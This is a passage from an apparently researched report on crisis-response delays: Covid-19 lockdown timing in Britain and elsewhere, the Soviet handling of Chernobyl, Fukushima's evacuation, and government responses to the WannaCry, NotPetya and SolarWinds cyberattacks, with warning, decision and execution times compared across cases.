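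The United States restricted entry quickly. On 31 January it declared a public health emergency and barred most foreigners who had recently been in China. Existing immigration law let the President impose the ban alone. But the virus was already in the country, and much of its spread during February went undetected because federal test kits were faulty. The President declared a national emergency on 13 March and issued voluntary guidelines three days later. The power to make people stay at home lies mainly with the states. California was the first to use it statewide, on 19 March, and a few states never did.

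| Place | Warning delay | Decision time | Execution time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wuhan | 27 December to 20 January, 24 days | 3 days | 8 hours |
| Taiwan (flight checks) | None | Same day | Same day |
| Italy | 30 January to 21 February, 22 days | 2 days for local lockdowns, 17 for the national one | About a day |
| Britain | 30 January to 13 March, 43 days | 10 days | Overnight, or 3 days until police could enforce it |
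| United States (California) | 30 January to 13 March, 43 days | 6 days | Hours |

The dates on which officials accepted the danger are debatable. If Italy's state of emergency counts as acceptance, its warning delay could be as short as one day, but its decision time would then be more than five weeks.

### Why a week's delay cost so much

The execution times above end when people had to stay at home, but the effect on the epidemic appeared much later. Someone infected the day before a lockdown typically fell ill about five days later and, if the illness was severe, went to hospital about five days after that. Pellis and colleagues found that cases usually kept growing at their old rate for at least nine days after a new restriction.

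During that time the virus was spreading exponentially, which means that the number of infections doubled at roughly regular intervals:

N(t) = N0 × 2^(t/d)

Here N0 is the number of infections at the start, t is the number of days since then, and d is the doubling time in days. Suppose a country has 1,000 infections and its government waits a week:

- If infections double every three days, it will have 1,000 × 2^(7/3), or about 5,000.
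- If they double every four days, it will have 1,000 × 2^(7/4), or about 3,400.

The same formula would apply to anything else that doubles at a steady rate, as some forecasters expect of AI capability.

Early studies, mostly using data from Wuhan, estimated that the epidemic doubled every five to seven days. An official who believed the seven-day figure would have expected a week's delay to double the epidemic. Pellis and colleagues used data from across Europe and found that confirmed cases had doubled about every three days before governments intervened. At that rate, a week's delay made the epidemic about five times as large.

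The nine-day lag made this worse, because nine days is three doublings, or an eightfold increase. If hospital admissions also double every three days and a government waits until the wards are an eighth full, they will fill up before its order has any visible effect. The government therefore has to act while most beds are still empty, when the case for closing schools and businesses looks weakest.

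Waiting also makes a lockdown longer, because infections fall more slowly than they rise. Arnold, Gilthorpe and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths*, estimated that daily cases in England grew by about 21% a day before the restrictions took effect and fell by about 4% a day under lockdown. At those rates, undoing one week of growth takes nearly five weeks of lockdown. In their simulations, England could have reached the same low level of new cases after 35 days of full lockdown instead of 69 if it had introduced its measures a week earlier.

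### What an earlier British lockdown might have done

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry, an official investigation led by the retired judge Heather Hallett, published its findings on these decisions in November 2025. Its *Module 2 Report* summed up the response of the country's four governments as "too little, too late" and called February 2020 "a lost month". It found that the lockdown of 23 March should have come a week earlier. According to the modelling it cited, that would have reduced deaths in England up to 1 July by 48%, or about 23,000.

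The estimate comes from Knock, Whittles and colleagues (2021), in *Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic*. Their model divides the population by age and by stage of infection, with separate groups for care homes and hospital patients. They fitted it to records of deaths, hospital admissions, occupied beds and test results in each of England's seven health regions. Then they moved the lockdown and ran the model again:

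| Start of lockdown | Estimated deaths to 1 July | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| A week earlier | 25,600 | 15,900 to 38,400 |
| Actual date | 48,600 | |
| A week later | 132,800 | 91,900 to 180,700 |

The range for the earlier date implies that the week's delay led to between about 10,000 and 33,000 additional deaths. The count also stops in July, before the second wave. Knock and colleagues noted that, unless the government had also brought forward its autumn measures, an earlier lockdown could have led to a larger second wave because fewer people would have been immune.

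In February 2026 the Office for Statistics Regulation, Britain's statistics regulator, criticised how the Inquiry had presented the figure. Its letter, *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry*, objected to the executive summary's claim that modelling had "established" the number. It also pointed out that the scenario moved both the lockdown and the voluntary measures of 16 March a week earlier, as Neil Ferguson, one of the modellers, had confirmed. In *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson*, Connah, the Inquiry's secretary, accepted that "established" was too definitive but said that the overall finding rested on all the evidence, not on one model.

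In *Was R < 1 before the English lockdowns?*, the statisticians Wood and Wit (2021) made a more basic objection, that there was "no sound basis" for using the Knock model to estimate deaths under a different timetable. Knock and colleagues let the rate of transmission change direction only on selected dates, mostly those of government measures. Those dates included 16 and 23 March but left out the start of self-isolation on 13 March and the closures of 20 March. When Wood and Wit rebuilt the model and let the rate vary more freely, they found that R, the average number of people whom each infected person infects, probably fell below one some days before the lockdown. An epidemic shrinks once R is below one. *Inferring UK COVID‐19 fatal infection trajectories from daily mortality data*, which worked backwards from deaths to infections, also found that infections were declining before the lockdown,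 and concluded that the decline would probably have lasted.

If they are right, the voluntary measures produced much of the effect that Knock and colleagues credited to the lockdown. That weakens the case for compulsion but not the case for acting earlier, because the scenario brought both sets of measures forward. Arnold and colleagues used a simpler method and also found that acting earlier would have helped. They moved both sets of measures a week earlier, kept the growth rates they had measured, and estimated 74% fewer confirmed cases and about 34,000 fewer deaths by 1 June. Most of that result follows from the formula. At 21% a day, cases grow about 3.8-fold in a week, so starting a week earlier leaves roughly a quarter of them.

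All these estimates assume that people would have changed their behaviour just as much a week earlier, when fewer were dying, and nobody can check that assumption. Delay very probably caused thousands of additional deaths in England, but the evidence does not support a figure as exact as 23,000. For the United States, Arnold and colleagues cite an estimate that acting a week earlier would have prevented 54% of reported deaths up to 3 May.

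### Imitation between governments

Sebhatu, Wennberg and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining the homogeneous diffusion of COVID-19 nonpharmaceutical interventions across heterogeneous countries*, found that almost 80% of the countries in the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, adopted the same four kinds of measure within two weeks in March. The dates would have varied widely if governments had timed their restrictions by their own outbreaks. The study analysed how long each of 36 countries took, from its first confirmed case, to introduce measures such as closing schools and workplaces, cancelling public events and restricting movement.

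The decisions of nearby governments were a good predictor of when a country adopted a measure. For each additional country in its region that had adopted the measure, a country's rate of adopting it was 32% higher, after adjusting for deaths, hospital beds, population density and other differences. A country's own death rate was a poor predictor. Countries with more hospital beds acted later, and so did stronger democracies, although the result for democracies was only just statistically significant. Strong democracies also responded more to what their neighbours did.

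Sebhatu and colleagues interpret this as mimicry. When nobody knows whether a measure works, a government that moves with the others is less likely to be blamed. But neighbouring countries were facing outbreaks at about the same time, and deaths lag infections by weeks, so a low death count in mid-March was a poor measure of the danger. It was sensible for officials to learn what was coming by watching hospitals fill up in northern Italy. Shared planning also explains some of the similarity. *The value conflict between freedom and security* points out that many national pandemic plans already included closing schools, though not borders.

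Governments that would otherwise have waited for their own hospitals to fill probably acted sooner because they copied other countries. But this made the timing in much of Europe depend on when Italy acted, and Italy had waited until its own outbreak was large. Copying cannot help the first country hit, and if that country makes a mistake, the countries that copy it repeat the mistake.

### Plans written for influenza

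Britain and the United States had detailed pandemic plans, and a 2019 international ranking had rated them the two best-prepared countries in the world. Hallett found that misleading assurances about Britain's readiness helped keep its governments from seeing how serious the threat was. *The global viralization of policies to contain the spreading of the COVID-19* found that countries with better-prepared health systems closed their schools later. Those countries may have been overconfident, or they may have had better reasons to think they could wait.

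The British plan dated from 2011 and was written for influenza. Flu spreads so quickly that contact tracing seldom stops it, and countries can stockpile antiviral drugs and adapt existing vaccines. British planners therefore assumed that a pandemic virus would spread whatever they did, and prepared to treat the sick and limit disruption. In 2019 the WHO likewise advised against contact tracing, quarantine of exposed people and border closures in an influenza pandemic. Taiwan used all three successfully against Covid-19 a few months later.

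British officials did not expect to contain a virus, so they had little reason to build a large testing system. Britain therefore lacked one when the warning came, and officials could not see how far the virus had spread. The plan did not include a lockdown, and Hallett called it "remarkable" that none of the four governments had anticipated the possible need for one. According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations*, a lockdown was already unavoidable by the time they first considered it. Britain already had the legal power to order a lockdown but had no protocol prepared for using it.

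Taiwan had prepared for a disease much closer to Covid-19. In 2003 it had 346 cases and 37 deaths from SARS, which is also caused by a coronavirus. Some infected travellers hid where they had been to avoid quarantine. Taiwan began routine fever checks at its airports that year and later built the central command system it used in 2020. It also linked its health insurance records to its travel records, so doctors could see whether a patient had recently been somewhere risky. Officials had been preparing for a report like the one of unexplained pneumonia in China, and they did not need proof of person-to-person spread to start checking passengers. The checks would have done little harm if the report had been a false alarm.

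Taiwan had other advantages. It is an island, so nearly everyone arrives through a few airports and ports, and people who remembered SARS were willing to wear masks and accept quarantine. Britain is also mostly an island, but by the time it took strong measures, the virus was spreading throughout the country.

Lack of experience explains only some of Britain's delay, because Britain delayed again that autumn, when officials had far better data and had already been through one lockdown. Hallett found that a short lockdown in England in late September or early October might have made the national lockdown that began on 5 November shorter or unnecessary. The Welsh government received advice on 5 October that it needed more restrictions and started a two-week lockdown 18 days later.

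### The costs of acting in haste

The epidemiologist Mark Woolhouse, who advised the British government during the pandemic, thinks the lockdowns themselves were a disaster. In *Take it from a SAGE adviser* (2025), he blames them for damaging a generation's education, adding hundreds of billions of pounds to the national debt and isolating millions of people for months. In a November 2025 article, republished by allAfrica as *Inquiry Says Covid Lockdowns Could Have Been Avoided*, he argued that there were other ways to protect people, so the choice was never simply between harsher restrictions and more deaths.

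Hallett rejects the view that the March lockdown was wrong, because the governments had clear advice that without it the death toll would be unacceptable. But she agrees that they had not properly examined what it would do to children, vulnerable people and the economy, and they began it with no strategy for ending it. Using existing public health law let the government act quickly but gave Parliament less chance to scrutinise the rules, which were often too complicated for the public to follow or the police to enforce.

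Wood and Wit think the long-term harm from the lockdowns could outweigh the lives saved, though they present this as a risk and not a forecast. They cite estimates that the British population lost at least nine million years of life to the increased deprivation caused by the 2008 economic shock, and would have lost about three million in an epidemic with minimal restrictions. The comparison leaves out the damage that an uncontrolled epidemic would have done to the economy as frightened people stayed at home and workers fell ill.

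Hallett and Woolhouse agree that Britain could have avoided its lockdown. Hallett thinks the advice of 16 March might have been enough if the government had given it earlier. On that view, Britain resorted to its harshest and least considered measure because the government had delayed for weeks. Similarly, Ireland guaranteed its banks overnight in 2008 after months of warnings.

India is a better test of whether speed itself does harm, because it locked down very early. On 24 March 2020, with 434 confirmed cases, the government gave about 1.4 billion people roughly four hours' notice of the lockdown. Millions of migrant workers immediately lost their jobs and lodgings, and many walked hundreds of miles home. Wood and Wit cite a UNICEF estimate that India's response to the virus, especially during the lockdown, led to about 150,000 extra child deaths and 60,000 extra stillbirths. According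 to an Indian estimate, the lockdown prevented 80,000 deaths. Both estimates come from models, and some of the children might have died anyway because the epidemic itself disrupted clinics. But with so few confirmed cases, India could probably have taken a few days to arrange food, transport and medical care.

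## Soviet secrecy and the delayed evacuation after Chernobyl

At 1:23 a.m. on Saturday 26 April 1986, reactor 4 at the Chernobyl nuclear power plant in northern Ukraine, then part of the Soviet Union, exploded during a test. Nearly 50,000 people lived about three kilometres away in Pripyat, the town that housed the plant's workers. Soviet officials could have protected people by keeping them indoors, moving them away, and stopping them from drinking contaminated milk. These measures were simpler than the lockdowns of 2020. Officials evacuated Pripyat in one afternoon, but they didn't begin until a day and a half after the explosion, and many people elsewhere waited much longer for a warning.

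### The first ten days

The first official reports described a fire but did not mention that the reactor had been destroyed. Makukhin (1986), a deputy energy minister, told the Communist Party's leadership in *Urgent Report* that the fire was out by 3:30 a.m., that staff were cooling the reactor core, and that health ministry officials saw no need to evacuate Pripyat. The plant's director, Bryukhanov (1986), described the situation in the town as normal in *On the Accident at V. I. Lenin Chernobyl NPP*.

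Moscow sent a government commission led by Boris Shcherbina, a deputy prime minister. At 8 p.m. that day Ukraine's transport ministry received a signal to send 1,100 buses and 233 army trucks, according to its own report, translated by the Wilson Center (1986). Vorotnikov, a member of the Politburo, the Party's ruling committee, recorded in *From the Diary of Vitaly I Vorotnikov* (1995) that Moscow learned during the night that the accident was much worse than the first reports had suggested. *Political Fallout* (Geist, 2014), a study based on Ukrainian archives, found that Shcherbina had not yet made a final decision on evacuation that evening, although many accounts say he ordered it then.

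The buses began loading at about 2 p.m. on 27 April, and the town was empty by about 5 p.m. Serdyuk (1986), in *Some First-Priority Questions in Connection with the Situation in the Region*, counted 27,500 people in the organised evacuation and about 20,000 who left separately. The bus evacuation went quickly partly because officials had called for the buses 18 hours before boarding began.

Nobody outside the Soviet Union had raised the alarm before Monday 28 April. Just before 7 a.m. that day, a radiation monitor went off as workers arrived at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden, according to the Kyiv Post. At 9:02 that evening, Soviet television news read a 20-second announcement of the accident, according to Wheat & Tares' *Chernobyl and the Burden of Responsibility* (2020). It admitted that a reactor was damaged and that people were hurt, but gave no safety advice.

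On 1 May, crowds marched in Kyiv's May Day parade, although radiation in the city had begun rising sharply the day before. By then, officials had evacuated only the area closest to the plant. About a week after the explosion, they widened the evacuation zone from 10 to 30 kilometres and evacuated another 68,000 people, according to the Wikipedia article *Chernobyl disaster*.

| Stretch | From | To | Length |
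|---|---|---|---|
| Warning delay | 26 April, 1:23 a.m., explosion | Night of 26–27 April, Moscow learns how bad it is | About a day |
| Decision time, Pripyat | Night of 26–27 April | 27 April, before 2 p.m. | Up to half a day |
| Execution time, Pripyat | 27 April, about 2 p.m. | 27 April, about 5 p.m. | About 3 hours |
| Explosion to public announcement | 26 April, 1:23 a.m. | 28 April, 9:02 p.m. | Nearly 68 hours |

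These delays could have happened because officials did not know how bad the accident was, because they knew but did not tell their superiors, or because the leaders knew but did not tell the public. Each explanation fits a different part of the record.

### Instruments that could not measure the danger

Bryukhanov reported radiation of "up to 1000" microroentgens a second close to the reactor, or 3.6 roentgens an hour. This was also the highest level the plant's working meters could show. Two days later the Politburo heard that radiation near the reactor was 1,000 roentgens, presumably per hour, which would be almost 300 times as high.

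A mistake in units may also have misled officials in Moscow about the radiation in Pripyat. Bryukhanov gave the highest level there as 14 microroentgens a second, more than 2,000 times the natural background. Geist quotes KGB reports from the same day that give 14 microroentgens an hour, which is roughly the natural background. If the KGB changed the unit by mistake, anyone who relied on its reports would have thought that Pripyat had no radiation problem.

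Staff accepted the poor readings more readily because they did not believe the reactor core was in ruins and thought they were still cooling it. The Politburo's first discussion, in the National Security Archive's *Extraordinary Session of the CC CPSU Politburo* (1986), shows that the situation had looked "more or less calm" from Moscow on Saturday until Shcherbina and the energy minister flew to the site. Ignorance therefore explains much of the first day's delay in Moscow. It is a less convincing explanation for officials in Pripyat, because Bryukhanov's own figures contradicted his description of the town as normal.

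### Local officials who waited for Moscow

Some people close to the plant understood the danger. Geist found that the Soviet civil defence organisation, whose job was to protect civilians in war and disaster, wanted to inform people and evacuate them promptly. Its officers protested against the delay. The Communist Party and the KGB held back because they worried more about the accident's threat to their legitimacy than about public health.

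Vladimir Gubarev, the science editor of the Party newspaper Pravda, visited the area from 4 to 9 May and complained in a letter to the Party's Central Committee. In the letter, published by the National Security Archive, he wrote that the radiation in the town was evident within an hour. Instructions that had been in force for 25 years gave local leaders the power to order an evacuation. Gubarev thought they could have moved everyone out on foot before the commission arrived, but "nobody was willing to take the responsibility".

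Gubarev's claim that the situation was so clear so soon is hard to reconcile with his report that civil defence had no working dosimeters, the instruments that measure radiation doses. His account of the habit of waiting for orders is more reliable, because he saw it himself in Kyiv more than a week later, when officials kept telling him that they had received no instructions "from the center". Like Ben Sliney on 11 September 2001, local Soviet leaders seem to have had the authority to act alone, but they could expect to be punished for causing a panic, especially if the danger proved small.

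The high threshold for evacuation gave officials another reason to wait. Under rules from 1963, they did not have to move civilians until each person's accumulated dose reached 75 roentgens. The commission's experts estimated that people in Pripyat were receiving about 4.5 roentgens a day, so reaching the limit would have taken more than two weeks. The commission's senior doctor was reluctant to recommend evacuating sooner.

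Pripyat's doctors gave out iodine tablets without waiting for the evacuation. Radioactive iodine collects in the thyroid, a gland in the neck, but tablets of ordinary iodine can fill the gland first and keep most of the radioactive iodine out. Between 60 and 70% of residents took the tablets within a day and a half of the accident, according to UNSCEAR's *Health effects due to radiation from the Chernobyl accident* (2011), a report by the United Nations committee on radiation. In people who took them, the tablets cut the total thyroid dose from radioactive iodine to about a fifth of what it would have been.

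### What the leaders kept from the public

By Monday 28 April the Politburo knew enough to warn people, having heard that the radioactive cloud had spread 60 kilometres and that 130 people had radiation poisoning. Viktor Chebrikov, the head of the KGB, said that "only a small circle of people know about the accident". Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, wanted to publish a statement quickly, and several members agreed. But they discussed the statement mainly as a way of managing opinion at home and abroad. Andrei Gromyko, the former foreign minister, wanted wording that would not cause panic. Nobody in the published excerpts proposed telling people to stay indoors or avoid milk.

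On 29 April the Politburo heard that the situation was "catastrophic", according to *April 29, 1986 Politburo Session Notes* (Vorotnikov, 1986). On 30 April the foreign ministry closed Kyiv to diplomats and foreign journalists, according to dispatches republished by BTA, the Bulgarian news agency. Kyiv's May Day parade went ahead the following day. Valentina Shevchenko, then the formal head of state of Soviet Ukraine, said in 2011 that Moscow had insisted on it, but Geist notes that she has contradicted herself about this, so it remains unclear who was responsible.

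Secrecy also failed to keep people calm. Gubarev blamed the panic in Kyiv mainly on a lack of information, and the panic grew when residents learned that officials' families were leaving. He thought simple figures for the city's radiation levels would have helped. On 8 May the Party told its propagandists, in a circular they were to destroy after reading, that the population was being "promptly and fully informed".

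The same day, the health ministry raised the permitted radiation exposure for the public tenfold. The journalist Alla Yaroshinskaya, who published the Politburo's secret records, argues in the National Security Archive's *Top Secret Chernobyl* (2019) that officials did this to empty the hospitals, which held 10,198 people for examination and treatment by 12 May. The timing is suspicious, but UNSCEAR found no cases of acute radiation sickness among the general public, so many of those patients may have had little reason to stay.

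Deliberate secrecy explains little of the delay in evacuating Pripyat but most of what went wrong afterwards. It was also the longest-lasting problem. Officials in Wuhan likewise suppressed early warnings about Covid-19.

### How Sweden found out

The Swedes first suspected their own reactor. Forsmark's managers sent home everyone they did not need to run the plant, about 600 people according to RFE/RL's *Chernobyl a radioactive emergency alarm has come from Denmark*, before they knew where the radiation came from. According to the Swedish National Institute of Radiation Protection's *Chernobyl* (1986), the institute heard about the alarm at around 10 a.m. and convened its emergency group half an hour later, and other sites soon reported high readings too.

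Sweden's defence research institute ran a network of air samplers built to detect nuclear weapons tests. At 12:15 p.m. the institute heard about Forsmark and analysed the latest filter from Stockholm. The mix of radioactive substances showed that they came from a reactor, not a bomb. The network also received calculations each morning of where Stockholm's air had come from, and that day's showed that the air had crossed the western Soviet Union. By about 1 p.m., roughly six hours after the first alarm, the institute had a list of five possible sites, including Chernobyl.

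Sweden could have noticed the radiation a day earlier. Some of its 25 permanent radiation stations recorded rising levels on Sunday 27 April, but staff did not start collecting the readings systematically until Monday. *Top Secret Chernobyl* (Savranskaya, 2020) reports that the CIA also learned of the accident only on 28 April, and first from Sweden.

The Politburo's discussion suggests that Moscow admitted the accident partly because Soviet leaders expected foreigners to find out, and not simply because Sweden forced it to. The published excerpts do not mention Sweden. In them, the prime minister, Nikolai Ryzhkov, reported that the cloud had reached Vilnius, and Anatoly Dobrynin, a former ambassador to Washington, said that the Americans would notice it anyway. The Swedish measurements then made it much harder for the leaders to play the accident down, and foreign radio stations began broadcasting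 safety advice to Soviet listeners.

Outsiders discovered the accident because radiation crosses borders and Sweden already had instruments to detect it. By then, people near the plant had been breathing contaminated air for more than two days, and outsiders could do little for them.

### The cost of late warning

The cloud contained iodine-131, which fell on pasture, passed into cows' milk, and collected in the thyroids of people who drank it. Children received the largest thyroid doses, partly because they drank more milk for their size. Iodine-131 has a half-life of eight days, so more than 90% of it is gone after four weeks, and a ban on fresh milk would have needed to last only a few weeks. UNSCEAR concluded that a ban would have reduced the doses significantly, but that Soviet measures were flawed because farmers, especially private ones, did not get timely advice.

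Between 1991 and 2005, doctors in the affected areas reported 6,848 cases of thyroid cancer in people who were under 18 at the time of the accident. By 2015 the number had reached about 20,000, according to UN News' *One in four thyroid cancer cases registered near Chernobyl site* (2018). The UN committee attributed about a quarter of those, roughly 5,000, to radiation. Many of the others would have occurred anyway as this group aged, and doctors also found more cancers because they were looking for them.

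Earlier warning would not have prevented all of the 5,000 cases, since nobody could have reached every farm on the first day. But Fred Mettler, a radiologist who contributed to the UN committee's work, told VOA (2011) that most of the cancers were preventable. Precautions were possible, since Poland quickly gave out iodine and Swedish farmers kept their cows indoors where the grass was too contaminated. Both countries were further from the reactor, so their much lower doses do not prove that these measures would have worked as well in Ukraine or Belarus.

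The 36-hour wait in Pripyat probably did less harm than the failure to stop people drinking milk. Evacuees from the whole area received an average dose to the body of about 31 millisieverts, roughly the same as three CT scans. Milk was the main source of thyroid dose for all evacuees except those from Pripyat. While officials debated whether to evacuate Pripyat, they could still have reduced the harm by keeping people indoors. Residents who stayed mostly indoors received about half as much iodine-131 to the thyroid as those who were mostly outside, but the authorities let children play in the streets.

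### Openness without good decisions at Fukushima

Sweden's radiation institute was open with the public, but found that people were still dissatisfied with its information and bought iodine tablets they did not need. Japan faced a more serious test of openness on 11 March 2011, when a tsunami cut off the power that cooled the reactors at the Fukushima Daiichi plant. At 4:45 p.m. the operator notified the government that emergency cooling had failed. The government publicly declared an emergency at 7:03 p.m. and ordered people within three kilometres to leave at 9:23 p.m. By the next evening it had extended the order to 20 kilometres.

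Japan also had a computer system called SPEEDI for forecasting where the wind would carry radioactive material. The accident had cut off data on how much the reactors were releasing, so technicians ran the forecasts with an assumed amount. The forecasts could still indicate which way the material would travel, though not the doses people would receive. Officials did not trust them enough to use them in planning the evacuation, and published the first ones only on 23 March. By then many residents of the town of Namie had fled north-west, into an area where fallout came down heavily on 15 March.

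The government's inquiry committee thought the forecasts could have helped towns choose when and in which direction to leave, but parliament's inquiry commission considered them too uncertain to guide the first evacuations. Evacuating quickly was also dangerous, and more than 50 hospital patients and care home residents died during the move or soon after it.

Japan stopped shipments of raw milk from Fukushima ten days after the tsunami, a measure that Soviet officials had failed to apply properly. But it was slow to help people outside its evacuation circles. From mid-March, measurements showed high radiation in the village of Iitate, most of which is more than 30 kilometres from the plant. The government did not designate it for evacuation until 22 April, six weeks after the accident.

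## Government response to WannaCry, NotPetya and SolarWinds

Governments have less direct control in a cyberattack than Soviet officials had over the buses and roads around Chernobyl. Most of the affected computers belong to companies, hospitals and households, and the people who understand the attack best often work for private firms. In 2017, the malicious programs (malware) WannaCry and NotPetya each disabled computers around the world within hours. In the SolarWinds attack, which became public in December 2020, hackers hid code in a widely used program and spied on some of its users for months. Within a day of learning about the attack, the US government told its agencies to disconnect the program. But it took months to name the attackers in all three cases, and private researchers and companies did most of the work to find and stop the attacks.

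### How a researcher stopped WannaCry

WannaCry was ransomware, software that locks a computer's files so that attackers can demand payment to release them. On Friday 12 May 2017 it spread between computers through a flaw in Microsoft Windows. It affected more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries, according to the National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017). Two months earlier, Microsoft had issued an update that fixed the flaw.

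The WannaCry attack began at about 9 a.m. British time, and hospitals in England's National Health Service (NHS) started reporting problems later that morning. The emergency team at NHS England, the national body that coordinates the service in a crisis, first heard about the attack at 1:06 p.m. NHS England declared a major incident at 4 p.m., but its role as leader of the response was not settled until 6:45 p.m.

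Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher, came home from lunch at about 2:30 p.m., got a copy of WannaCry, and noticed that it tried to contact an unregistered web address. He registered the address to track the malware, as he had done with several thousand others in the previous year. He did not know that WannaCry shut itself down whenever it got a response from the address.

Hutchins learned that evening that registering the address had stopped WannaCry, according to his account in MalwareTech's *How to Accidentally Stop a Global Cyber Attacks* (2017). At about 6:23 p.m. he asked an employee to examine the code, and the employee wrongly concluded that registering the address had set the ransomware off. Another researcher had posted the opposite conclusion online, and Hutchins tested it on his own machine. WannaCry did nothing while it could reach the address, but locked his files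 when he blocked the connection. The National Audit Office dates this *kill switch*, a mechanism for shutting down a program in an emergency, to the evening, but by Hutchins's account it was already working when he asked the employee to examine the code.

Hutchins doubted that WannaCry's creators meant to build a kill switch. He thought the check was a clumsy attempt to make the malware hard to study, because security laboratories often set up their test machines so that every address seems to answer. The attackers could have released a new version without it. Thomas Bossert, the US homeland security adviser, told a White House briefing that December that American companies had been well prepared, but added that "we got lucky" and would not be so lucky next time.

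The kill switch probably spared many hospitals. WannaCry locked computers at 34 English hospital trusts (the bodies that run hospitals and some other services). Of these, 29 were in two regions, and NHS England believes those regions suffered most because the malware reached them before Hutchins stopped it.

### Warnings that the NHS could not enforce

Besides the 34 infected trusts, 46 others reported disruption, so the attack affected at least 80 of England's 236 trusts. Some of the 46 had switched off their email and other systems because central advice did not come early enough. WannaCry also infected 595 general practices. The NHS counted 6,912 cancelled appointments and estimated the total at about 19,500, based on the usual ratio of follow-up to first appointments. Hospitals cancelled at least 139 urgent referrals for suspected cancer, and five had to send emergency patients elsewhere.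 NHS organisations reported no cases of harm to patients, but they did not collect figures on everything that went wrong.

Most of the infected machines ran Windows 7, which Microsoft's patch would have protected. On 17 March and again on 28 April, NHS Digital, the service's technology agency, had asked trusts to apply the patch, but it had no power to give them orders, and nobody had a formal way of checking whether they had followed its advice. NHS Digital had inspected the cyber-security of 88 trusts, by invitation, and none had passed.

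If the March alert was the first credible warning, the warning delay was eight weeks. The alert concerned a flaw rather than an ongoing attack, so a fairer measure of the response on the day is the three hours between the first call to NHS England and the declaration of a major incident. But the eight-week delay did more harm, because the malware had already been spreading for four hours before that first call.

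The health department had a response plan but had not tested it locally. Trusts reported the attack to various bodies, including the local police. Many could not use email, so staff shared information through WhatsApp on their own phones. On the evening of the attack, a Friday, NHS England asked every trust to confirm by midnight that it had installed the patch or repaired its systems. Most general practices close at weekends, so they had two days to prepare for Monday. By Sunday evening, 44% of practices had the necessary patches.

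In the United States, which WannaCry hit less hard, the government mainly passed on information, and it did so quickly. Jeanette Manfra, a senior official at the Department of Homeland Security, told the same White House briefing that she had all the major internet providers on the phone or in her operations room by mid-afternoon. By 9 p.m. more than 30 companies had joined her calls, all voluntarily, and the department published technical advice that night.

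### Five minutes at Merck

The NotPetya attack began on 27 June 2017, less than seven weeks after WannaCry. Hackers had broken into a Ukrainian company whose accounting software many firms in the country used, and delivered the malware through that software. It then spread through corporate networks to other countries.

At the American drug company Merck, NotPetya infected 10,000 machines in 90 seconds and 20,000 in five minutes, according to a court opinion summarised by PropertyCasualty360 (2023). It eventually reached more than 40,000. No official could have received a warning and issued an order in that time, and a researcher working as fast as Hutchins would have been hours too late. Only precautions Merck had already taken, or automatic defences, could have protected those first 20,000 machines.

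The official US statement put the cost of NotPetya only at "billions of dollars". Bossert later confirmed to Wired that a White House assessment had put the total above $10 billion (quoted in Xanni, 2018). The shipping company Maersk alone lost $300 million, and ports around the world closed, according to Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018). The security firm ESET estimated that 80% of the damage was in Ukraine, but that probably refers to infections rather than money, because several Western companies lost hundreds of millions of dollars each and Merck claimed $1.4 billion from its insurers.

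Merck's insurers refused to pay because the policies excluded "hostile/warlike action". In 2023, almost six years after the attack, a New Jersey appeals court ruled that the exclusion did not cover a cyberattack on a non-military company, even if a government was behind it.

### The order to disconnect SolarWinds

SolarWinds is an American company whose Orion software helps organisations monitor and manage their computer networks. From about March 2020, hackers distributed malicious code inside Orion's updates, which customers then installed. Nobody raised the alarm for about nine months, until the security firm FireEye discovered the code in December while investigating a break-in at its own network. SolarWinds disclosed the attack on Sunday 13 December. The company had more than 300,000 customers (Gray, Bower and colleagues, 2020, *CISA Issues Emergency Directive to Federal Agencies to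 Mitigate Compromise of SolarWinds*), but only those running certain versions of Orion were exposed.

The same night, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued an *emergency directive*, a binding order to federal civilian agencies on how to deal with an urgent threat to their networks. CISA told the agencies to look for signs of intrusion and to disconnect or switch off the affected products immediately. They had until noon on Monday to report that they had finished (CISA, 2020).

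CISA had standing authority under a 2015 law to issue the order, and had issued four earlier emergency directives. The order was also easy to follow, since the agencies ran their own copies of Orion and only had to turn them off. They lost a tool for monitoring their networks but could manage without it for a few weeks.

Switching off Orion did not remove hackers who had already moved to other parts of a network. In January 2021 CISA told agencies that wanted to keep using the software to install a repaired version, which the National Security Agency (NSA) had examined. This applied only to agencies that had found no sign of further intrusion (CISA, 2021).

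This response was very fast when measured from the first credible warning. But most of the delay came before anyone detected the problem, as in Uganda's 2022 Sudan virus outbreak.

### Why it took months to name the attackers

Officials call the public naming of an attacker *attribution*. It usually has to come before sanctions or criminal charges, which need a target.

| Attack | Start to discovery | Discovery to US attribution | Discovery to US sanctions |
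|---|---|---|---|
| WannaCry | Hours | 7 months, North Korea | None announced with the attribution |
| NotPetya | Hours | 7½ months, Russian military | 8½ months |
| SolarWinds | About 9 months | 4 months, Russian foreign intelligence | 4 months |

Attribution is hard because hackers can work from other countries and through intermediaries. Investigators compare the code, methods and servers with those from earlier attacks, and some of their evidence is secret. Bossert denied that the government had been too slow to attribute WannaCry and said that the harm from a mistake would have outweighed the benefit of a quick answer.

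That explains only part of the delay. According to The Hill, the press reported in June 2017, about a month after WannaCry, that the NSA believed North Korea was responsible, and British officials publicly blamed North Korea in October. Many private experts had also blamed Russia for NotPetya before Britain and the United States did in February 2018, according to Insurance Journal (2018). Governments seem to have spent much of the time becoming more certain and bringing in allies. By the time of the WannaCry announcement, five other governments had seen the American analysis and joined in blaming North Korea.

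The delay in assigning blame did not leave computers unprotected, because a patch works no matter who wrote the malware. It may have weakened deterrence, but these cases do not show by how much. NotPetya struck before any government had publicly blamed anyone for WannaCry, but blaming North Korea sooner might not have stopped the Russian military.

Penalties were also limited. In March 2018 the US Treasury sanctioned Russia's military intelligence agency, the GRU, which it held "directly responsible" for NotPetya, according to Axios' *Treasury Dept. sanctions Russian cyberactors for election meddling* (2018). Such sanctions block any property the target has in the United States and bar Americans from doing business with it. They cost a spy agency far less than the 2022 reserve freeze cost Russia's central bank. Bossert said the United States had already used almost every measure it had against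 North Korea, which left little room for more pressure.

### Why governments lack a lever over private computers

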